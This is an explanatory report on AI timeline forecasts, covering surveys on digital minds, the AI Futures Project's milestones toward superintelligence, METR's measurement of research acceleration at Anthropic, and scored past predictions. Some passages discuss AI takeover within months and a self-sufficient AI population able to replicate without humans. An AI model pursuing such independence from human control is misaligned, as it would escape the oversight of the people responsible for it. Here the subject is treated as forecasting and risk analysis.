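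Researchers can give close dates for HLMI and subjective experience without thinking that one requires the other. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI could reach human-level performance at various tasks without subjective experience. A majority of the public thought experience was necessary for a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but no ability got a majority among the researchers. For many members of the public, a machine that could do every job would have to be conscious, so their forecasts of human-level AI may include sentience even when the question doesn't mention it. Most researchers would need another reason to include it.

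### Specialists expect general AI to come first, or sentience never to come

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked about the order in which digital minds and general AI would arrive. They surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mainly researchers on digital minds, AI and philosophy, plus seven professional forecasters. They defined a "digital mind" as a computer system with subjective experience whose capacity to be benefited or harmed was at least roughly that of a typical human, so a small robot that suffered about as much as a mouse would not count.

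Participants' median estimates of the chance that a digital mind would exist were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050, 65% by 2100 and 73% at any time. The remaining 27% is only partly doubt about machine consciousness, since the median chance that digital minds are possible in principle was 90%. Participants also allowed for bans, a deliberate choice not to create digital minds and, most of all, a catastrophe that would prevent their creation. Someone who held all the median views and assumed that digital minds will arrive at some point would give even odds of their arriving by about 2038, when the overall chance passes half of 73%.

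The respondents probably take digital minds more seriously than most of their colleagues do, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. The specialists in digital minds gave a median of 50.5% for 2040, while the forecasters gave 15%. Seven people are too few to settle anything, but one would expect this difference if people interested in the subject tend to predict earlier dates.

Participants gave a median 27.5% chance that the first digital mind would come before AGI, defined as a system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Their answers formed two groups, one near zero and the other around 50%. The remaining 72.5% includes futures in which digital minds never arrive, so it isn't the chance that general ability comes first and sentience follows. Dividing 27.5% by 73%, the median chance that digital minds ever arrive, gives about a 38% chance that the first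 one precedes AGI if one does arrive. This is approximate because both figures are medians and at least one participant wasn't sure whether to assume that digital minds would exist.

Many participants were more confident about AGI than about digital minds. Someone who expects AGI within a few years but has no idea when machines might feel will say that AGI probably comes first, even without a theory connecting the two. The definitions also affect the expected order. AGI has to do some economically valuable tasks that need a robot body, which a digital mind presumably doesn't need, and this delays AGI. Digital minds are delayed by the requirement that their welfare be comparable in size to a human's. One participant expected large numbers of machines with lesser feelings to exist before any met that requirement.

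### The functionalist case for a shared date

The main philosophical reason to link ability with feeling is functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Several participants in the survey by Caviola and Saad relied on it, and some mentioned an argument about gradual replacement. In this argument, surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. If feeling required living cells, the person's feeling would fade while they went on thinking and talking as before, which seems implausible.

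If this is right, developers could create sentience by accident. Evolution produced sentience in animals that had to survive in complicated surroundings, where rewards were rare and came late. AI companies increasingly train systems under similar pressures to make them more capable, and this training might also make them sentient. Some participants went further and argued that general intelligence needs emotions.

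The most basic objection to a shared date is that functionalism may be false and experience may need a biological body or brain. A functionalist can also reject it, because the replacement argument is about a machine that copies the organisation of a brain, and a machine organised very differently can do the same work as a person. AI systems have acquired their abilities in a different order from animals and may lack structures that feeling depends on. The participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, yet they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system, for which the replacement argument is weaker.

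A functionalist might equally expect sentience *before* general ability, since a mouse presumably feels pain with a far simpler brain than a person's. Some participants cited today's AI as evidence that a system can have ability without experience, but this assumes that today's AI feels nothing. Caviola and Saad also record a worry that people keep raising the standard for what counts as a digital mind. Before large language models, people usually expected digital minds to come before AGI. Now they usually expect the reverse, and it isn't clear that any discovery about consciousness justified the change. Functionalism is a reason to think that the two dates are correlated, but it doesn't determine how far apart they are.

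### No agreed test would settle when sentience arrived

AGI forecasts are hard to grade when nobody has defined AGI. AIMS clearly defined sentience, but its five-year sentience forecast will still be impossible to grade in 2028, because no agreed observation shows whether a machine meets the definition. For conversation, general ability or AI research, organisers can at least run a test whose result everyone can see, even if they choose a poor test.

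Asking AI systems whether they are sentient wouldn't help much. Caviola and Saad's participants expected a minority of systems without experience to claim falsely and consistently that they had it, and a minority of real digital minds to deny it. With millions of systems in use, even small minorities would produce many false claims and denials. An organiser could instead ask a panel of experts or the public to vote, as LEAP does for AGI. That would give a result, but forecasters would be predicting opinion, as Kurzweil did when he predicted that people would accept machines' claims to be conscious. Caviola and Saad's participants expected society to be divided on the question even ten years after the first digital mind.

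This makes sentience an awkward condition to include in a joint threshold. Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely people would be to recognize whether an AI system had subjective experience, and the median answer from both researchers and the public was 60%. Suppose a forecast requires both general ability and *confirmed* experience, and that general ability is certain to arrive this century. The researchers' medians give a 70% chance of experience by 2100, so the chance of confirmed experience by then is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Because this is below 50%, the median date for the joint threshold is after 2100, more than half a century later than the researchers' date for HLMI.

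The public's answers may imply no median date for the combined event. A 25% chance of "never" leaves a 75% chance that AI with subjective experience will ever exist, and 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%. These products are rough because they combine medians from separate questions and assume that people who can tell will also agree. Still, a forecaster with these views should give less than even odds that the combined event will ever be judged to have happened, however capable the machines become.

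## What dates result when AI research automation is forecast separately?

A company can measure how much of its research AI does and how fast its models improve, even though nobody can check whether those models feel anything. This lets forecasters split recursive self-improvement into steps and date each one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has done this in unusual detail. In November 2026, its forecasters expected AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027. They individually gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts in nearly every field by the end of 2027.

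### Four steps from coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the whole sequence from automated programming to superintelligence. Together with later updates, it gives these milestones:

- **Automated coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
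- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher needs to be good only at developing AI. TED-AI is a joint threshold because it must also match the best lawyers, historians and doctors at the mental part of their work. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion began with a machine more capable than TED-AI, but in this sequence self-improvement starts with much narrower systems.

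The coding and research milestones are defined by choices that no company is likely to face. No company will fire a thousand engineers to test whether AI can replace them, so someone will have to judge what the company would have preferred. It is therefore easier to put these milestones in order than to confirm that one has been reached.

### How the model links the steps

The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If developers double the computing power and find algorithms that need half as much for the same result, effective compute quadruples. As it grows, AI takes over more of the coding, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster.

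Later, AI also improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this second phase lets the model forecast what happens after AI surpasses human researchers. The paper's simpler model treats coding and research taste as one skill. It gives a single date for nearly complete automation, about 2032, but cannot forecast how quickly superintelligence would follow.

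In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made three estimates of when the automated coder would arrive, by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can do, the revenue of the leading AI company, and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. The project preferred the speed-up method, and a simple version of that method is easy to check.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over unaided work doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

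The date depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Starting from a speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, moves the date to spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. But the surveys don't measure the same thing. The earlier figure, 1.25, is a median for people selected as heavy users of the company's coding tool, while the later one, 4, is a geometric mean from another survey. Some of the apparent growth may come from this change, and the employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

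Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The methods are only partly independent, though, because the same person chose the values for each, and the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

### The authors' dates moved sharply in 2026

The table shows the forecasts from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August update, and the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

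| Update | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| April | Eli Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| August | Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| August | Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
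| November | All authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| November | All authors | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes these personal views from the model's output. For example, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland adds time to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

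Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies might slow AI down, the unconditional dates are later, as they are for LEAP's forecast of AGI.

The November update followed a METR report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Three months earlier, the project had judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It now judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of that scenario. The chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

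Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the speed-up METR reported | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much speed-up each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
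| Extrapolating employees' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they mostly rely on data from one company. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates would be wrong at once. The February date moves later if the model must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

Forecasting TED-AI separately provides information that a date for the superhuman researcher alone would leave out. Suppose the most cautious author gives the researcher a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 35% chance. If TED-AI can't come first, these forecasts imply a 20% chance that the year ends with AI that outperforms human AI researchers but still falls short of top experts in other fields. The update's full title places the "intelligence explosion" in 2027 without specifying which milestone to expect.

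### Cotra's three probabilities for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, published predictions in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. For the end of that year, she gave a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research and development, a 5% chance of AI that dominates top human experts, and a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI.

Her test for automation is whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and have progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%, a figure she admits is arbitrary. In January she thought firing them would almost halt progress.

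Passing Cotra's test is a different event from reaching the AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher milestone. Suppose the best human team alone makes one unit of progress a month, AI alone makes 1.5, and the two together make three. A company choosing between them would prefer the AI, so the AI meets the superhuman researcher milestone. But firing the humans would halve the pace, so the AI doesn't pass Cotra's test. A forecaster who calls both events "automated AI research" could give two different dates for it without being inconsistent.

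To dominate top experts, a single AI system would have to achieve ambitious long-term goals in any field better than the world's leading expert, using a similar amount of time and money. The main way Cotra saw for this to happen in 2026 was for AI to automate AI research around the middle of the year and then improve very quickly. If that were the only route, her numbers would imply a 5 ÷ 10 = 50% chance that expert-dominating AI followed automation by the end of the year. Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, gave a median estimate of over two years between weakly general AI and superintelligence.

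A person who was asked only for the chance of "AGI in 2026" could have given any of Cotra's three figures, which differ by a factor of four. By March, she thought her software forecasts for the year were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

### Why self-sufficiency needs more than intelligence

In another Planned Obsolescence article, Cotra proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a clearer milestone than AGI, a term whose definition she thinks people keep weakening. She defines such a population as one that could make more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died.

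AI systems depend on chips, buildings and power stations, all of which wear out. Without people, the systems would have to use robots to maintain power stations and replace broken equipment. The systems could at first make more copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but this would eventually stop working. To keep growing, they would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power stations. They would also have to find new materials when old sources ran out, and cope with any pollution they caused.

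A machine could have all the necessary knowledge and still not be self-sufficient, because people might continue to run the power stations. The milestone therefore depends on what people have built and handed over, as well as on what AI can do. Cotra considers this useful because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, so anyone who expects a long delay disagrees with her about something important.

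This explains why self-sufficiency comes last in Cotra's forecasts for 2026. The main route to it within one year required AI near the level of top experts, which would then quickly redesign industry using existing machines and the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that companies were producing. Over a longer period, the order could reverse, because many competent but unexceptional systems with a large robot industry might sustain themselves before any single AI surpassed the best physicist. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency could come within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She also thinks there may be a time when nobody is sure whether the last few human workers are replaceable.

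### What forecasters expected faster research to lead to

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience forecasting AI. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

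The organisers then asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of threefold acceleration rose to 18%, while the AI experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. The AI experts may have already expected AI to do this, or they may have doubted that it would be enough to cause the acceleration. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers altogether, the AI experts thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

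The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. The organisers asked about four extreme outcomes, including global energy use doubling or halving in a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each outcome, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained.

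Part of the disagreement came from treating faster progress and AGI as one milestone. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, although the question was only about the pace of progress. The superforecasters were split on this, and they also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. The exact percentages mean little because there were only 18 participants, and some seem to have misunderstood the definition of acceleration. The written reasons are better evidence, because they show that people could agree fairly closely about faster research and still expect very different consequences.

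LEAP's fourth wave, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, approached AI research through more ordinary measurements. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains, the organisers designed the questions to learn about the mechanism behind a possible explosion in AI's abilities. The median expert gave these forecasts:

| Measure | Starting point | Expert forecast |
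|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | – | 14% in 2026; 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Capacity of very large data centres | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million in 2025 | $20 million by 2030; $32 million by 2040 |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with at most a year's experience | 7% | 7.8% in 2040 |

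Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming test, a level the median expert had forecast for five years later. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them. This makes the jump less impressive, but the forecast of 14% for 2026 was still too low.

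None of the measures gives a date for the automation of research, so each is at best a proxy for it. A company's value per employee can rise because investors are excited, and companies can hire fewer beginners because the economy is weak. The panelists' written reasons for their forecasts included both a stock-market bubble and better AI agents, so their similar numbers don't show that they agreed about what AI would do.

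### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave forecasters something closer to a direct measurement. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

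METR used a score that combines many benchmarks to compare how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The last column below applies this share to the part of each estimate above 1, so 1.9 becomes 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

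| Analysis | Total speed-up | Speed-up if AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Range across other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 greatly affects the forecasts based on this report. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case the lower figure could understate its progress.

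*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR also says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

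The result also applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is easy to read as a claim about every ability.

The pilot survey's participants were judging a larger change. Two years of growth in effective compute at 1.9 times the old rate would equal 3.8 years of progress at the old rate, but their question required six. The comparison is rough because the starting periods and measures differ, but METR's finding alone would not have settled their question.

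Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February but still much less than full automation. Humans supervised the work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The projected date depends on the shape of the growth curve. If the share started at 1% and continued to rise by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 99% in early 2028. If it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it would do so by mid-2027. Neither projection allows for the last tasks being much harder to automate, although researchers surveyed in 2018 by Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected a 25-year gap between automating 90% and 99% of paid tasks. Even an AI that leads 99% of the work under supervision might still need its supervisors.

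### When expecting an event counts as reaching it

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes enough acceleration or expects it. In a securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

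Because of the word "or", Anthropic meets this threshold if the acceleration happens or if the company comes to expect it, whereas a joint threshold would require both. Anthropic could meet it by correctly foreseeing the acceleration a year ahead, or even by expecting an acceleration that never comes. A forecaster who correctly predicted the date of the announcement would therefore not have predicted when AI reached a particular level.

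This is a reasonable design for a safety rule, because precautions take time to prepare and a company that waits for proof may act too late. It also makes disputes over measurement less important, and Anthropic had already faced such disputes. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

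An earlier dispute, in May, involved the opposite kind of merging. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Evidence that AI cannot replace researchers is weak reassurance if a partly automated laboratory can already do research much faster.

Forecasters need a separate question for each half of the threshold. One could ask when an outside evaluator will first estimate that AI has doubled the pace of research, and the other could ask when Anthropic will first announce that it expects such a doubling.

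### Can partial automation lead to runaway improvement?

AI research could be automated in stages, according to a commenter on the newsletter Interconnects who set out the argument behind *AI 2027*. AI that fully automates research engineering could plausibly arrive within a few years. Human researchers without AI might then need about five more years to build AI that automates the rest of AI research. But if help from the automated engineers made progress five times faster, for instance, this would take only one year, and the resulting AI researchers would speed up the next step again.

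Recent evidence has persuaded some specialists that this process is close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research depends on computing power as well as labour. If progress grows with the square root of each input, labour would have to become 1.7² ≈ 2.9 times as productive to produce that speedup without more computing power.

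The same dependence on computing power is a reason to doubt a runaway acceleration. Suppose each new generation of AI takes 30% less time to build than the last, starting from 12 months. Ten generations would take 39 months instead of 120. But if six of the first 12 months go to training and experiments that AI cannot shorten, and only the other six shrink by 30% each time, ten generations would take 79 months, and no generation would take less than six. If each discovery is also harder than the last, the savings could disappear.

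In its August update, the AI Futures Project added the time needed to train new models with improved algorithms, which made very fast progress less likely in its model. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the step from automated coder to TED-AI take at least six months. These changes slow the forecast acceleration but don't rule out runaway progress. More efficient algorithms could reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and better research taste could reduce the number of experiments.

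Human work can be a bottleneck too. In a discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Kwa, one reader considered a job in which coding takes half the time and the other half goes to work that can't be skipped. Even instant coding would at most double output in that job. Another reader reported that AI let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. This limit would disappear once AI could do the remaining work, so the project gives coding and research taste separate dates.

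Tadepalli's objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) concerns the source of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli thinks the computing power used for experiments is a likely driver. If so, some of the speed-up depends on the number of chips, which software cannot increase. LEAP's experts expected the capacity of very large data centres to grow by about 17% a year between 2024 and 2030, though better chips would also provide more computing power per gigawatt.

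Tadepalli's other objection is about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. In the AI Futures Model, this step consists of more AI research, so faster research brings TED-AI closer. Sceptics argue that AI also needs data from fields such as law or medicine, which researchers cannot produce by running more experiments on AI. METR's report contains no evidence about this step. Someone who doubts that skill at AI research will spread to other fields could accept every number in the report and move the date for automated research several years earlier without changing the date for superintelligence.

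## How do recent forecasts score when each capability is graded separately?

Forecasters have predicted separate dates for many AI abilities since 2016, and by December 2026 some of those forecasts could be graded. The results are uneven. AI solved famous mathematical problems more than two decades before researchers expected, but it still failed at more than half of the freelance projects in one test of ordinary paid work.

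### Mathematics came about two decades early

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to predict when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The table grades four of the six tasks that the researchers expected to take longest. Assuming an exponential wait, as in the earlier calculations, converts each median into a rough probability that AI will be able to do the task by the end of 2026. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

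| Task | 50% date | Implied chance by end of 2026 | Outcome by December 2026 | Brier score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire a new home | 2040 | 12% | No known demonstration | 0.01 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 | 11% | Disputable | 0.01 if not met, 0.79 if met |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | 10% | Met | 0.81 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | 8% | Met | 0.85 |

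The two mathematical tasks are the easiest to grade. Ajeya Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions by mid-August 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports hundreds more solutions by October. In September, AI also solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set that includes the survey's example of a long-standing problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was also produced with AI in November.

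The machine-learning paper is harder to judge. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), a scorecard for an annual review of the field, records that a workshop at the leading conference ICLR accepted a paper by The AI Scientist-v2. Workshops usually have lower standards than their host conferences, so one acceptance is weak evidence that AI can write high-quality papers.

The forecast for house wiring is still unresolved. The question was about feasibility, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that AI can't do the task. Nor does it make the forecast wrong, because researchers gave the task only an even chance of being feasible by 2040.

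They also expected the two mathematical tasks to come last, but those came first, so moving every date earlier by the same factor would not have fixed the forecast. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, even later than in 2023. AI solved one less than two years after that survey.

The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hides this mistake. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. It hasn't arrived, because machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people, so that forecast currently scores 0.01. Someone who graded only this joint threshold would think the researchers had judged the pace of AI well.

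### The same proofs produce very different scores

LEAP asked its panel for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (quoted in Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). The median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 (Bazir, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*) and 60% for 2040 (Murphy and colleagues). Todd, a panel member, gave 7% for December 2027.

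| Forecaster | Deadline | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | December 2027 | 7% | 0.86 |
| LEAP's median expert | 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| LEAP's median expert | 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| LEAP's median expert | 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |

The median expert scores well on the 2040 question and badly on the 2027 question, although the answers reflect one view of how fast AI would progress. A reviewer who quoted only one of these two forecasts could call the experts right or badly wrong, depending on which they chose. The three answers together show that the experts expected AI to do this eventually, but much later than it did.

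LEAP's question is easier to satisfy than it may look, because "substantially assist" means a mathematician could do much of the work. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter. The AI system has to work independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal has to publish the result. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't settle this question by themselves, and its answer depends partly on how long a journal takes to review a proof, which has little to do with what AI can do. The median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

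LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon also became outdated quickly. The time horizon is the length of software tasks, measured in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete with 80% success. In Wave 8, the panel forecast the longest horizon by the end of 2026, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median before the survey had closed.

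The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours. At the AI Futures Project's April estimate of four to four and a half months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in late 2026. The experts' date would be right only if each doubling took about three years. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, and in October it still seemed on track.

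### How people did on the forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, worked with two other groups to score a survey in which 421 visitors to the AI Digest website forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. The participants were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

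The first half of the survey was about five benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
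| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and too low on the other two benchmarks. The earlier scores include results from OpenAI's o3, which came out around the time the survey opened. Without o3, the FrontierMath score was only 2%, and some participants answered before the organisers had updated the figures. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested some of the strongest models on it, so the true figure may be higher.

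Cybench was the biggest miss. Epoch AI suggests that some participants didn't extrapolate the trend, while others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores that would make their models look dangerous. A published score requires both a capable model and a company willing to report it, and the second group seems to have been too pessimistic about the reporting.

The second half covered risks and effects on society. Participants gave the probability that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models:

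| Risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | – |

The three scores average 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%. The weapons question shows how people can overlook an easier route to an event. A model would reach OpenAI's "high" level if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create a known kind. Many participants argued, probably correctly, that new threats would be hard to develop. But either condition was enough, and GPT-5.2 met the second.

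Participants' median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, when OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated baseline explains only part of the error.

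Participants overestimated public concern about technology. The median participant expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Why short and long timelines scored about the same

Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

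This is less surprising given that people can expect HLMI late without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly. Epoch AI points out that they may instead doubt that high scores lead to HLMI. Its example is Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmarks measure.

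Suppose two people both forecast 40% on FrontierMath for 2025. One thinks general ability will arrive three years after AI masters such tests, and the other thinks it will take thirty. They get the same score for 2025, and neither has to change their date for general ability. To find out who is right, they would need to forecast something that happens between those two milestones, such as how much unsupervised research AI does or how many ordinary jobs it can complete.

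A model can beat the human score on RE-Bench and still be unable to run a research project. RE-Bench problems are tidy, with quick feedback and few things happening at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

The survey tests this only over a narrow range of opinion. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four fifths of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. The result may not hold for people who expect HLMI in the next century.

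### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra had forecast ten specific tasks for 2026, alongside the more extreme milestones described earlier. In each of five fields she chose an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with a chance of about 20%. On August 13 she assessed all ten, with much of the checking done by AI models:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
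|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 who has had 50 hours' practice | Not done |
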